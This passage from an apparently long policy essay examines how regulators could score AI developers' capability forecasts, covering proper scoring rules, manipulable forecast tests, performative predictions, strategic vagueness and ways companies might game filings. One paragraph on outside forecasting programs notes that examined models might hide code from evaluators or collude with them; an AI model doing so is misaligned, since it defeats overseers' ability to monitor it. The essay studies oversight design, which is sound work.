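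| OpenAI's automated researcher | No success rate | March 2028 | Only the date, so far |
| Anthropic's sabotage risk for future models | "Very low" | While models stay within the scope | No |
| Anthropic's expected doubling of progress | A factor of two, open to several measures | With future models | Not yet |
| Anthropic's forecasts of a future model's metrics | Redacted | Redacted | No, but METR may be able to |

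Only the GPT-4 predictions, which OpenAI published in 2023, qualify. Anthropic's claim in August that AI had not yet doubled its speed included a number, but it was about the present. Developers may still forecast well without publishing the results, and the forecasts METR saw show that they do at least some forecasting.

Some scoring is possible even if the forecasts stay secret. Once Anthropic finishes the model that its forecasts describe, METR could compare the forecasts with the results and publish only how many results fell inside the expected range and whether the misses were high or low. Competitors would learn little about how to train a better model from a statement such as "seven of ten, with all three misses too low". Anthropic would have to let METR see the results and agree not to redact the score.

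## What a forecast error tells a regulator

Suppose METR did publish a score like that for Anthropic, with seven of ten results inside the expected range and all three misses too low. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster giving 80% ranges would miss at least three of ten results about a third of the time, assuming the results were independent, which results about a single model are not. An official who knew only the score couldn't tell whether Anthropic forecasts well.

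A forecast can be wrong for four reasons. The developer may have been unlucky. It may have used a method that fails for everyone, such as extending a trend that has just changed. It may understand its own model poorly. Or it may have filed a forecast it didn't believe. Bad luck calls for no response, and a failed method calls for new filing rules. Poor understanding is a reason for more tests and closer supervision, and misreporting is a reason for an investigation.

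### Telling the causes apart

| Cause | Other forecasters on similar questions | Direction over several filings | Reasoning in the filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Mostly right | Both ways | Sound |
| A method that fails for everyone | Wrong by similar amounts | Usually the same way for all of them | Follows accepted practice |
| Poor understanding of the model | Mostly right | Either way | Has gaps or unexplained steps |
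| Misreporting | Mostly right, unless they have the same motive | The way that benefits the developer | Conflicts with the trial runs or with internal forecasts |

In the invented filing, the developer forecast a score of 55% and the outside team measured 71%. If the developer's uncertainty followed a bell curve with the 80% range it gave, it would miss by 16 points or more about one time in 25, so chance is a possible explanation but not a very good one. Suppose four other developers forecast their own models' scores on the same tasks that year. If all four forecasts were 12 to 18 points too low, something probably changed for the whole industry, perhaps the tools for eliciting what models can do got better. If all four were within a few points, the problem is more likely with this developer.

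Experts sometimes make the same mistake. In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, scientists forecast whether five attempts to replicate earlier experiments would succeed. All five attempts failed, but only 39% of the forecasts, excluding those of exactly 50%, had rated failure more likely than success. An official who had consulted only one of these scientists might have attributed a widely shared error to that person's incompetence.

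Comparing developers with one another has a weakness, since all of them may gain from making their models look less dangerous. Chan, in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, suggests a control group of independent people who know only basic facts about the model, such as its size and training computation. A developer that predicts worse than this group probably doesn't understand its model well. If its predictions are also always too low, the regulator has reason to ask whether the developer is underpredicting on purpose.

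A regulator needs several filings to learn much from the direction of the errors. If high and low misses are equally likely, five in a row will fall on the same side by chance one time in 16. Such a run can also occur when a shared forecasting method fails, as extending the old trend in pretraining loss through 2026 would have. A run of low forecasts is therefore not in itself evidence of dishonesty.

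The written reasoning is probably the best evidence of whether the developer misunderstood its model or misreported it. An official can repeat the calculation. The developer's three trial runs implied a final loss of 1.67, so if the filing gave 1.75 from the same runs, the developer would have to explain the difference. If the developer left post-training out of its reasoning, it either misunderstood what it was building or was pretending to. Internal documents with a forecast of 68% would settle the question, but an official would need access to the company to find them.

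### How many filings it takes

An official can compare forecasters using the Brier score, which applies to forecasts of yes-or-no events, such as whether the finished model will break into a particular test network. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, so lower is better. A forecast of 90% scores (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 if the event happens and 0.9² = 0.81 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

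The Brier score is a proper scoring rule. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call a rule strictly proper if a forecaster expects its best score only by reporting what it believes. The algebra for the Brier score is short. If the developer believes the probability is p and reports f, its expected score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

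The developer can't change the first term on the right. The second term is zero if the developer reports f = p and positive otherwise, so any misreport makes the expected score worse.

A developer that always files forecasts of either 90% or 10%, and is calibrated (events it calls 90% likely happen 90% of the time), has an expected score of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. A developer that knows nothing and always files 50% scores 0.25, so the expected gap between them is 0.16.

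The knowledgeable developer's score has a standard deviation of 0.8 × √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.24 across filings, so the standard error of its average over n independent filings is 0.24/√n. The gap equals two standard errors when √n = 3, which takes nine filings. Even then, the knowledgeable developer has about a 5% chance of scoring worse than the ignorant one, which happens if it misses three or more of the nine forecasts.

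Most interesting questions about a new model are harder to forecast than that. If a developer's honest forecasts can be no more confident than 70% or 30%, its expected score is 0.21 and the gap shrinks to 0.04. The standard deviation is 0.4 × √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.18, and the same calculation gives 84 filings. A company that made three large training runs a year, with one forecast each, would need 28 years to file that many.

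The natural remedy is to ask for more forecasts about each run. This helps much less than one would expect, because the forecasts tend to be right or wrong together. If post-training works better than the developer expected, the model will probably beat its forecasts on coding, on cyberattacks and on long tasks all at once. When n scores have a correlation of ρ with one another, their average is as precise as that of

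n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent scores. For 20 forecasts with a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 20/10.5, or about 1.9. A thousand forecasts about the same run would still be worth no more than two. To get the equivalent of nine independent filings, the official needs about five runs with 20 forecasts each. The study of cancer researchers has the same limitation: it collected 773 forecasts, but they concerned only five replications.

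A Brier score is also hard to interpret without knowing how predictable the outcomes were, and more data does not solve this problem. A score of 0.21 is excellent if nobody had good reason to be more than 70% sure of any answer, but poor if the answers were fairly obvious. Foster and Vohra's survey of their own field, *Calibration* (2011), concludes that proper scoring rules are good for comparing two forecasters but can't validate one forecaster alone when the true odds are unknown. An official should therefore attach little meaning to a developer's Brier score until somebody else has answered the same questions.

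### When low forecasts cost more than high ones

A regulator has good reason to penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates. Chan considers this but points out that it would give developers a strong incentive to overestimate, as they might under Salvador's approval scheme.

The distortion is easy to calculate when the penalty is proportional to the error. Suppose each point of underestimate carries four times the penalty of each point of overestimate, and the developer is considering raising its forecast by one point. The extra point adds one unit of penalty if the result falls below the forecast and removes four if it falls above. Raising the forecast therefore reduces the expected penalty until the result is four times as likely to fall below the forecast as above it. The developer's best report is thus the 80th percentile of what it expects, whereas with equal penalties it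 would be the median.

In the invented filing, the median is 55%, and the 80th percentile (again assuming a bell curve) is about 62%. A developer that files 62% is doing what the rule rewards, and it would not be useful to call that lying. Patton and Timmermann's *Properties of Optimal Forecasts* shows that under unequal penalties, an optimal forecast can lack the usual properties of a good one, including errors that are expected to average zero. An official who checked the filings for bias would therefore find it even in those of a competent developer.

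The regulator can account for the penalty rule when it interprets forecast errors. Under a four-to-one penalty, results should exceed the filed figure one time in five. A developer whose results exceed it half the time is forecasting too low, and one whose results never do may be padding its forecasts. Chan suggests looking for consistent overestimation and penalising it, but the evidence accumulates slowly, because even a developer that pads nothing has about a one in nine chance of going ten independent filings without a result above its forecast. Chan also suggests judging the reasoning as well as the number, which the regulator can do from the first filing.

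### Passing a test without knowing anything

The ignorant developer discussed so far always files 50%. A cleverer one would study how the official checks forecasts and choose its numbers accordingly. Economists have worked on this problem since the 1990s, mostly using weather forecasters as the example, and their main results are discouraging.

*Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) begins with an easy case. The tester compares the average forecast with the proportion of events that happened, and fails the forecaster if the two are far apart. A forecaster who knows nothing can start at 50% and keep a running total of its forecasts minus the events. If the total is below zero, it forecasts 100% next time, and if the total is above zero, it forecasts 0%. The total never gets further than half an event from zero, so after 20 questions the average forecast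 is within 2.5 percentage points of the true frequency, whatever happened. The forecaster passes even if the outcomes alternate yes, no, yes, no, which makes every forecast after the first completely wrong.

A calibration test is stricter. It collects all the occasions on which the forecaster said 70% and checks that the event happened on about 70% of them, and does the same for every other number. This catches the running-total trick. But Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster with no knowledge can pass this test too, provided it may choose its forecasts partly at random. In outline, the argument goes like this:

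1. Treat the test as a game in which Nature picks the outcomes and the forecaster picks the forecasts.
2. Suppose Nature had to reveal its odds first. The forecaster could announce those odds, rounded a little, and would pass.
3. The minimax theorem of game theory applies to games of this kind. If the forecaster has a good reply to every plan that Nature might reveal, then it also has a single randomised plan that does well against all of them with nothing revealed.
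4. The forecaster follows that plan and will very probably look calibrated, whatever the weather does.

Almost nothing in these steps is specific to calibration. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, saw that the second step works for any test that gives a verdict after a finite number of forecasts and passes people who report the true odds. He used the same theorem to show that a forecaster can pass every such test, whatever the outcomes.

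Olszewski and Sandroni extended the result to tests with no deadline, which can reject a forecaster at any time and use unlimited data, as long as the verdict depends only on the outcomes and forecasts so far. They also considered a contract that rewards forecasting and punishes failing the test. If an informed forecaster would accept the contract, so would an ignorant one, even one that judges the contract by its worst possible outcome. Heavier fines therefore can't deter ignorant forecasters without also deterring informed ones.

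*Testable Forecasts* (Pomatto, 2019) gives an example of how little a developer may need to know to pass a forecasting test. The official has a benchmark forecast and passes any developer that gave the actual record of outcomes a higher probability than the benchmark did. With ten yes-or-no questions, there are 1,024 possible records. The developer picks one at random, with equal chances for each, assigns it zero probability, and spreads its benchmark probability over the others, so that each becomes slightly more likely than under the benchmark. The developer fails only if the record it ruled out occurs, so it passes with a probability of 1,023 in 1,024.

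### What makes a test useful again

These theorems rest on assumptions, and a regulator can drop several of them.

The developer can submit its whole theory at the start, stating what it would predict at each stage for every possible course of events, including those that never happen. In *A nonmanipulable test*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) built a test that an honest expert passes and a strategic one cannot be sure of passing. They explain in their 2008 paper that such tests must use predictions that depend on data nobody has seen yet. Foster and Vohra warn in their survey that catching an ignorant forecaster this way can take an extremely long time. Still, the idea suits declared plans rather well. A filing could include statements such as "if the loss on day 50 is below 1.75, the finished model will solve more than 60% of the tasks". A developer that makes up its forecasts as it goes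 along can't supply many such statements in advance.

A tester can also rule out some patterns in advance. Pomatto assumes that the truth belongs to a known family of processes and shows when a good test exists. Roughly, some average over the family must differ clearly from every member. The official then compares the developer with an imaginary outsider who knows only the family and predicts from that average. For pretraining loss, the family might be the curves that a scaling law allows. But the official will reject a correct forecast that falls outside the family, which is an unattractive rule in a field where surprises are common. Stewart (2009), in *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing*, similarly gives the tester its own beliefs and finds that the tester can then usually distinguish informed experts from uninformed ones. The tester does reject some informed experts, in cases where it would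 quickly have learned the odds without them.

Keeping the choice of test secret gives the official only limited protection. No forecaster can be sure of passing every possible test at once, but a developer that can guess how likely the official is to use each test can still make forecasts that will probably pass, even if it doesn't know what will happen.

Computational difficulty also offers some protection against ignorant forecasters. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2009) describes a simple test that such a forecaster can fool only by solving very hard computational problems. Its questions concern something like the factors of large numbers, so it is more a proof that fooling a test can require heavy computation than a test a regulator would give an AI company.

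Using several forecasters is the most practical protection. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's *Comparative testing of experts* shows that if one of two experts knows the true odds, a simple test based on their records can identify which one, to any desired precision and in a fixed time. The condition matters because, according to a later result reported by Foster and Vohra, experts who are all ignorant can each produce forecasts that pass such a comparison.

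A regulator need not assume that an AI company will solve a minimax problem before filing. A regulator that knows something about scaling and can compare several developers is also in a better position than the tester in the theorems. But the results are still a strong argument against certifying a developer as a reliable forecaster on the grounds that its own past forecasts look calibrated.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

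Unlike a weather forecaster, a developer has some influence over whether its forecast comes true, as OpenAI did with its research intern. The developer decides how long to train its model, how much reinforcement learning to add and when to stop.

Oesterheld and colleagues study forecasts that affect the event they predict. They call a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster believes after it is published. In their example, a newspaper publishes the probability of a bank run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The honest forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%, because publishing any one of them makes the probability of a run equal to the forecast. Their expected Brier scores are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09, where lower is better. Of these three, a forecaster who cares only about the score should avoid 60% and has no preference between 10% and 90%, even though one makes a bank run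 unlikely and the other makes it likely.

The best-scoring forecast is often dishonest. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022), an earlier paper by the same Alan Chan who proposed the control group, models an event whose probability moves towards the forecast. Suppose that without any influence a model has a 70% chance of passing a test, and that the real chance moves a fifth of the way towards whatever the developer files. Filing 70% would be honest and correct, but Chan's formula gives 76.7% as the best report under the Brier score. Filing 76.7% raises the true chance to only 71.3%, so the developer has overstated it by more than 5 points. Overstating improves the developer's expected score because it pushes the event closer to certainty, and events close to certain are easier to score well on.

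Chan adds audits to the model. If the developer expects an additional penalty equal to the square of its misreport, its best report falls from 76.7% to 72.5%. Bigger penalties bring the report closer to 70%, but cannot make it exactly 70% under a strictly proper scoring rule. Chan finds that the best report is 70% if the developer instead receives a fixed payment and faces an audit penalty that grows with the misreport, because it then has nothing to gain from the outcome. However, Chan admits that the auditor needs some idea of the true probability to recognise a misreport.

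A cleverer scoring rule can't remove the difficulty in general either. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for yes-or-no questions, some rules make the best-scoring report arbitrarily close to honest, if there is a limit on how strongly the forecast affects the event. But the stakes in such rules vary absurdly. In their example, the rule pays a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one half. With three or more outcomes, no rule works. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 from the true probabilities, measured as the straight-line distance between the two lists of five numbers.

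Reducing the developer's influence over the test result seems more promising than perfecting the rule. If an outside team chooses the test and does the elicitation, the developer has fewer ways to move the result towards its forecast. But the developer still makes the final training decisions, and it might use them to aim for the forecast it filed.

The regulator can also affect the outcome by reacting to the forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) uses the example of Covid-19. If a forecast of many infections makes officials impose social distancing, which keeps infections low, and a forecast of few makes them do nothing, so that infections rise, either forecast proves wrong. A forecaster can avoid this by giving a separate forecast for each response, with few infections under distancing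 and many without it. Both forecasts can be correct, as long as they affect infections only through what the officials do.

A filing could follow the same pattern, with one forecast for a run that continues under current security and another for a run that pauses for extra tests. But Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules don't guarantee correct forecasts here, because the forecasts influence which case occurs and only the forecast for that case is scored. A developer that expected a better score from a pause could exaggerate the danger of continuing, and if the run then paused, the exaggerated forecast would never be scored.

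Boeken and colleagues offer two solutions. One ties the forecaster's score to how well the decision turns out for the decision-maker. Liability for harm might do this to some extent for an AI developer. The other scores the forecaster on an unbiased estimate of the distance between its forecast and the probabilities that resulted. For squared distance and a yes-or-no event, this estimate requires at least two independent outcomes under the same forecast, but a developer usually trains a given model only once.

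### Chan's prediction evaluations

Chan's essay on predicting model behaviour begins from a different worry. Testers try a model in a limited number of situations, and users then put it in many others. If the people who tested it can't predict how it will do on some further tests, they probably can't predict what it will do in use either. Chan proposes measuring this directly with what he calls a prediction evaluation. In his main example, a developer has asked a regulator for permission to release a high-risk model and has submitted its test results:

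1. The regulator builds a new set of tests of the same general kind, but with more varied inputs.
2. It puts the developer in a controlled, monitored environment where the developer can't run the new tests on the model.
3. It gives the developer a detailed description of them.
4. For each test, it asks whether the model will succeed, yes or no.
5. The developer submits its predictions.
6. The regulator compares them with what the model does.

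A developer whose forecasts do little better than chance has shown that it doesn't understand how its results carry over to new situations. The regulator could ask for more tests before release, require stricter monitoring, or block release or further training until the developer predicts better. Chan leaves open which of these would be appropriate and when.

A company could also run the procedure internally to decide how far to trust its own tests, and investigate further if the model is more capable than expected. A regulator could run it on its own staff, or on a business that uses models on a large scale.

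If the developer can run the tests before predicting the results, its predictions are not evidence that it understands the model. The regulator might therefore describe the tests only in outline, withhold some of them, or limit the developer's time, computing power or access to the model. Chan warns against limits so strict that nobody could predict even a well-understood model. It is also unsettled which kind of test to use. Tests built around a specific misuse, such as cyberattacks, matter more to regulators, but simpler artificial tests may show more clearly how a model generalises.

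Chan acknowledges several doubts about measuring prediction accuracy. A developer that is unsure about its tests could run more of them, and if the model looks safe in all of those, the earlier surprises may not matter. Accuracy may also vary too little between developers or models to be worth measuring each time. If nobody can predict test results, a regulator benefits from learning that once but gains nothing from confirming it for every model. It is also unclear who should run these exercises and whether regulators have the staff for it.

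A developer can score well above 50% on yes-or-no questions without any insight into which tests the model will pass. Chan gives 50% as the chance level for these questions, which is right for someone who tosses a coin, but if the model fails nine tests in ten, a developer that answers "no" every time is right 90% of the time. Comparing the developer with a control group deals with this, because the control group can also answer "no" every time.

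A prediction evaluation is done on a model that already exists, so it can't replace a forecast made before training. But it isolates poor understanding, one of the four causes of error, without requiring years of filings. A regulator that received a plan for a new training run could conduct a prediction evaluation on the developer's previous model and use the result to decide how much weight to give the plan's forecasts.

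### A forecast of danger as a trigger

The economist Abaluck (2026) proposes in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* that a government agency or an outside body, rather than the developer, should run the forecasting. It would build a set of forecasting programs on top of frontier models. These programs could read, but not change, the code, training runs and research notes of every leading AI company. Each would independently estimate the probability of specified disasters over the next one, three, six and twelve months, assuming the company's current and planned work continues.

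The estimates would appear on a dashboard, and a company whose estimates crossed a threshold would face regulation. Abaluck's preferred response is to pause frontier development there and have people audit the company thoroughly. Work would resume once the same forecasts had shown a lower danger of resuming for a fixed period. Companies above a certain size would also need authorisation for any training run or release whose forecast risk was too high, so a run could be stopped before it started.

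Abaluck wants every forecast to be as exact as a prediction market contract. One example is conditional on OpenAI releasing a future model, GPT-7, for general use before 1 June 2028 without enhanced safeguards against biological misuse. The event to be forecast is an AI-assisted biological incident that kills at least a million people anywhere in the world by 1 June 2029, with access to GPT-7 as a substantial cause.

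Abaluck extended ForecastBench, an existing benchmark of forecasting questions, and found that the best AI models had improved since 2024. By 2025–26 they were about as good as the median member of the public but still behind superforecasters. No people answered the later questions, so this comparison links the two periods through two older models that answered questions from both. Until models catch up, Abaluck would supplement their forecasts with less frequent ones by superforecasters.

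The evaluators would first have to predict frequent events, such as release dates, scores of unreleased models and minor security failures, better than both public forecasts and superforecasters who lack the inside information. This comparison is sensible because it avoids relying on calibration alone. But being good at predicting release dates doesn't establish that a program is good at predicting biological disasters. Checking small probabilities directly takes a great deal of data. An official needs about 400 independent forecasts to find out, at two standard errors, that events given a 2% chance really happen 1% of the time, and nobody will ever have that many for catastrophes.

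A developer that doesn't make the forecast can't misstate it, but can still hide the evidence behind it. Abaluck proposes fines, loss of authorisation and criminal liability for deliberate concealment, and regular audits to check that the evaluators see everything. The models under examination might also hide code from the evaluators or collude with them. To make that harder, the agency would use evaluators of different origins and not reveal which ones. Abaluck doesn't expect these measures to prevent all evasion.

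Abaluck writes that a 10% chance of human extinction within a year would clearly demand immediate action, but leaves the exact threshold, somewhere between zero and 10%, for separate analysis. The conditional forecasts are also of limited use because they show that a company's present course is dangerous without showing which remedy would help. And when a forecast triggers a pause, nobody finds out whether it was right, because it assumed that work would continue.

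## Vague filings and other ways to game them

An official can score a forecast only if it is precise enough for the result to prove it wrong. The sentence "we expect a substantial improvement on software tasks" fits a final score of 55% as well as one of 71%. A developer may write this way carelessly, or it may be practising strategic vagueness, which means wording a filing loosely on purpose so that no outcome can contradict it. Even an honest developer may do this once it notices that only precise statements can cause it trouble.

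### Why silence should fail

In theory, people will disclose a fact that outsiders can verify even if they are free to stay silent, a result that Grossman and Milgrom published independently in 1981. *Module 4*, a set of Duke University lecture notes by Jiang (2025), illustrates it with a manager who is selling a firm. The firm's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The manager knows the value and may keep quiet, but can't lie. Buyers who hear nothing might at first offer the average, 1/2. Managers whose firms are worth more than that then have a reason to reveal the value. Buyers realise that the remaining firms are worth between 0 and 1/2, so they offer 1/4, and managers whose firms are worth between 1/4 and 1/2 disclose too. The offer falls to 1/8, and the process continues until every manager has disclosed.

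Officials can check much of a declared plan, including the number of chips, the results of the trial runs and the contract with the outside testers. If a developer leaves out its trial runs, an official can reasonably assume that the results were bad, so a developer with good results will probably include them.

The argument assumes that disclosure costs nothing and that the audience knows the company has the information. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) argues that companies may also stay silent when they don't know what their audience wants to hear. Readers of a public filing want opposite things, since a forecast that a model will be highly capable may worry a regulator but please investors.

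A capability forecast fails a more basic condition. Officials can inspect the trial runs, but not what the staff believe about the final model, and the staff may have no firm belief at all. Dye showed in 1985 how much this second possibility matters. Suppose there is a probability p that the manager knows nothing and has to stay silent. Buyers can no longer treat silence as the worst possible news, and managers with bad news can hide among those with none. When values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the equation in Jiang's notes has a simple solution. Informed managers stay silent if their firm is worth less than

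√p / (1 + √p)

If 4% of managers know nothing, informed managers whose values fall in the worst sixth keep quiet, and this rises to the worst third if 25% know nothing.

Developers often can't predict what post-training will add, so a developer with an alarming internal forecast can plausibly claim the same. A regulator can weaken this excuse by asking for internal planning documents, since Anthropic, at least, has forecasts of this kind and showed them to METR. Detailed filings from competitors would also help, because, as Jiang notes, bad news from a firm's peers makes the firm more likely to disclose its own. Even if the regulator required every developer to file a forecast, a developer could still submit a vague one.

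### Low, medium or high

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much an audience can learn from statements it can't check. To adapt their analysis to filings, suppose the danger of a planned AI model is a number from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. The developer knows the number and the regulator doesn't. The regulator wants supervision to match the danger, so that a model at 60 gets supervision of 60. The developer wants 5 points less, and it can file whatever it likes without penalty.

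The regulator can't rely on exact numbers in this setting. If it believed them, a developer with a model at 60 would file 55. If the regulator learned to add 5, the developer would file 50, and each further correction would lead to a lower filing. Rough categories can remain credible because moving down a whole category would bring the developer less supervision than even it wants. Crawford and Sobel proved that the developer reveals, in effect, only which interval the danger lies in.

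To find the intervals, write the developer's bias as a fraction b of the scale, here 5/100 or 1/20. At each boundary, the developer must be equally content with the words on either side. This makes every interval 4b wider than its more dangerous neighbour. If the narrowest of N intervals has width w, they fill the scale when

Nw + 2N(N − 1)b = 1

Since w has to be positive, 2N(N − 1)b must be less than 1. Utgoff (2005) derives the same limit in *Credible Signaling in the "Letter of Recommendation" Game*. With b = 1/20, three intervals give 0.6 and four give 1.2, so the developer can use at most three distinguishable messages. With b = 1/4, two intervals give exactly 1, which is not less than 1, so the filing carries no information.

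Heller (2026), in *Cheap talk and strategic communication*, calculates the intervals for a bias of 1/20. Heller's sender wants more rather than less, so the order here is reversed:

| Filing | Danger it covers | Supervision the regulator chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 53 | 27 |
| Medium | 53 to 87 | 70 |
| High | 87 to 100 | 93 |

A developer whose AI model is at 90 on the scale would like supervision of 85. Filing "high" would result in supervision of 93, which is 8 points too many, while filing "medium" would result in 70, which is 15 too few, so the developer files "high". An official can take that word fairly literally because no developer in this theoretical model wants to exaggerate. "Low" covers more than half the scale.

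Even three words reduce the regulator's typical (root-mean-square) error in judging the danger from 29 points, with no filing, to 13. A bias of 1 point would allow seven words and reduce the error to 6 points, but a bias of 10 points would allow only two words. These are the best cases, since it is also an equilibrium for the regulator to ignore all filings and for developers to write anything they please.

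So a developer may reveal no more on a form that requires a number than on one with three boxes, since "55%" can carry as little information as "medium". The regulator would do better to reduce the bias, which is the gap between what the developer wants and what the regulator wants. That gap depends partly on how the regulator responds to alarming forecasts. It will be smaller if the regulator responds with extra tests and pays for them than if it forbids the run every time.

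Asking developers to rank dangers might also help. Utgoff shows that a professor who wants good jobs for two students, but cares more about the better student's job, can credibly tell an employer which student is better. A developer could similarly rank two dangers of its planned model, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, so that officials know where to assign their testers. But this works only if the developer minds scrutiny of the greater danger less than scrutiny of the other. If it most wants to keep testers away from the greater danger, it will reverse the ranking.

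The model leaves out the fact that training runs end with a result, which officials can compare with a precise forecast. This check is weak, because officials need many filings to judge a forecaster and the developer has some influence over the test, but it gives a regulator a starting point.

### Six moves and what it costs to stop them

A developer can pad its forecast to avoid exceeding it, and has reason to if penalties fall mainly on underestimates. Fixed questions make this harder. The regulator could ask every developer for the probability that its finished model will solve more than 50%, 60% and 70% of the same 200 tasks. To pad its forecast, a developer whose best guess is 55% would have to raise all three probabilities and keep them consistent with its trial runs and the figures it gives its own managers. However, officials must write the questions before they know what the next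 models can do. Developers will also prepare for the dangers the questions cover and may neglect others.

Instead of padding, the developer might file a very wide range. In the invented filing, it could replace 45 to 65% with 10 to 95% and almost never be wrong. Requiring probabilities for narrower bands would make it show where in that range it expects the score to fall, but it could still spread the probabilities evenly and claim not to know. To discourage this without punishing errors, a regulator can require security and monitoring that suit the top of the range. A developer that files 95% as a serious possibility would have to protect the model as though it will score 95%. This would also burden an honest developer whose unusual design makes the score hard to predict.

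A developer can avoid the filing altogether by splitting a run. The invented run uses 3 × 10²⁶ operations, but four runs of 7.5 × 10²⁵ would each stay below a threshold of 10²⁶. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) calls one version of this "compute structuring", in which a developer divides a run into parallel workloads at different cloud companies. A cloud company could notice the traffic when the workloads exchange results, but newer methods need little of it. The computers that trained INTELLECT-1 over the internet synchronised only once every 38 minutes. A regulator could count all the computation that goes into one model and check the total against logs from every supplier. Suppliers would then have to share information about their customers, which they will dislike, and the shared records would be another store of secrets to protect.

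*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes a related trick in which a developer trains a large "teacher" model above the threshold, never puts it on the market, and uses it to train a smaller product that stays below. A rule about products would miss the teacher, but a rule about training runs would cover it as long as officials check for models that a company keeps to itself. This loophole is therefore an argument for attaching oversight to declared plans.

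A developer willing to break the law could try to hide the whole run. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) considers an extreme case in which each node has a home-grade internet connection and no more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. It assumes a government that monitors internet traffic, power and water use, satellite images and heat, and inspects suspicious buildings. At the invented run's efficiency, one such node would perform about 3.5 × 10²³ operations in two years, the paper's maximum run length, so reaching 10²⁶ would take nearly 300 nodes. A well-known company with investors and thousands of staff would find that hard to conceal. To catch an unknown group, the government would need all of the monitoring and inspections, which are expensive.

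Shifting work into post-training is easier and may be legal. The developer forecasts its pretraining loss, which it can do well, describes the rest as "fine-tuning for usefulness and safety", and does most of the unpredictable work under that heading. The regulator could require a supplement to the filing before any post-training stage above a set size. With a threshold of 5% of the declared computation, the invented developer would have to file before any stage that would occupy its whole cluster for more than about five days. The regulator could check compliance using logs that sort computing by type of work. But developers often choose the next stage after seeing the results of the last one, so the rule would slow down experiments that use little computation. Company and regulator would also argue about categories, such as whether producing artificial training data counts as training.

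Once the model exists, the developer can make the result match the filing by testing it badly. Weak elicitation could explain why the invented developer measured 58% and the outside team 71%. Outside testing is the obvious answer. Larsen and colleagues, writing about limits on loss, want auditors who can read the training code and datasets. Those auditors might also train the model a little further to bring out abilities that the company had deliberately obscured. Such testing requires skilled people and very deep access, and each additional person with access to the weights gives a thief another way to obtain them. The regulator also has to decide how hard the outsiders should try. It could ask for both a test with a fixed budget, which allows a fair comparison with the forecast, and an open-ended one, which gives a better idea of the danger.

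The last way to game a filing is to keep amending the forecast. Suppose the developer files 55%, raises this to 60% when post-training begins and to 66% a few weeks later, then files 70% the day before the outside team measures 71%. Its final forecast is off by one point, though its first was off by 16. If the regulator keeps a time-stamped copy of every version, it can score the first forecast separately from the later ones. The developer can keep the text private from everyone else by publishing only a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the document that would change if anyone altered a single letter. However, a developer whose first forecast stays on its record has less reason to correct it, and the regulator wants to hear corrections while the run is still going on.

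### Penalties for not reporting a change

A regulator can encourage corrections by fining developers for unreported departures from their plans rather than for wrong forecasts. Fines for wrong forecasts would encourage vague filings. If the invented model's score passed 65% during post-training, for example, the developer might have three days to tell the regulator. It would not be fined if it reported promptly, but it would be if the regulator found from the logs that it had known and said nothing. The first draft of California's SB 1047 treated honest errors in roughly this way.

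The size of the fine matters because reporting may be expensive. A two-week halt for review would cost the hypothetical developer about $67 million in idle chips. If it expected a one-in-four chance of being caught, it would gain by not reporting unless the fine exceeded $268 million. California's current maximum is $1 million per violation. The regulator could instead make reporting cheaper by letting training continue during a short review, though this would give up some of the protection the report was meant to provide.

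### When accountability discourages learning

Strict penalties can lead a developer to learn less about its own model. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (2018) explains that a sender has no reason to pay for information it would withhold. If studying a question in less detail saves money, the sender will learn only what it is willing to pass on, and will then tell the audience everything it knows. An auditor who searched such a developer's files would find no hidden forecast, and the filing would be complete but uninformative.

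Suppose the invented developer could run a test before training that has a 20% chance of revealing a dangerous hacking ability in its trial models. If such a finding led to a two-week halt, the test would carry an expected cost of about $13 million on top of its price, and managers might decide not to run it. Their ignorance would also help other companies, because in Dye's model more of the informed companies can stay silent when more companies know nothing.

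A regulator can require certain studies before it accepts a filing, so that a developer can't choose to stay ignorant of the most important dangers. Officials then have to decide which studies to require, and companies might do only those.

The regulator can also offer a safe harbour, a promise not to punish a company for what it reports. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that workshop participants thought companies may otherwise have strong reasons to suppress information that would make everyone more aware of the risks. The protection has to be narrow. It can reasonably cover a mistaken forecast, but it shouldn't spare a company a penalty for failing to guard a model it had forecast would be dangerous.

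Amodei's outline for legislation would leave existing liability intact, so someone harmed by a model could quote the company's own warning in court, and the company's lawyers would probably recommend vague wording. A legislature could keep forecasts out of court, but that would deprive victims of some of the best evidence that the company knew of the risk. The case for this protection seems much stronger for forecasts than for facts about security or computing, which a company has no honest reason to state vaguely.

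### Secret or public

Companies also have a commercial reason to say little, because competitors read public filings. In Jiang's notes, a cost of disclosure has the same effect as the possibility that managers have no information: those with middling or bad news keep quiet. If company valuations are spread evenly over a range and disclosure costs a tenth of that range, the worst fifth stay silent.

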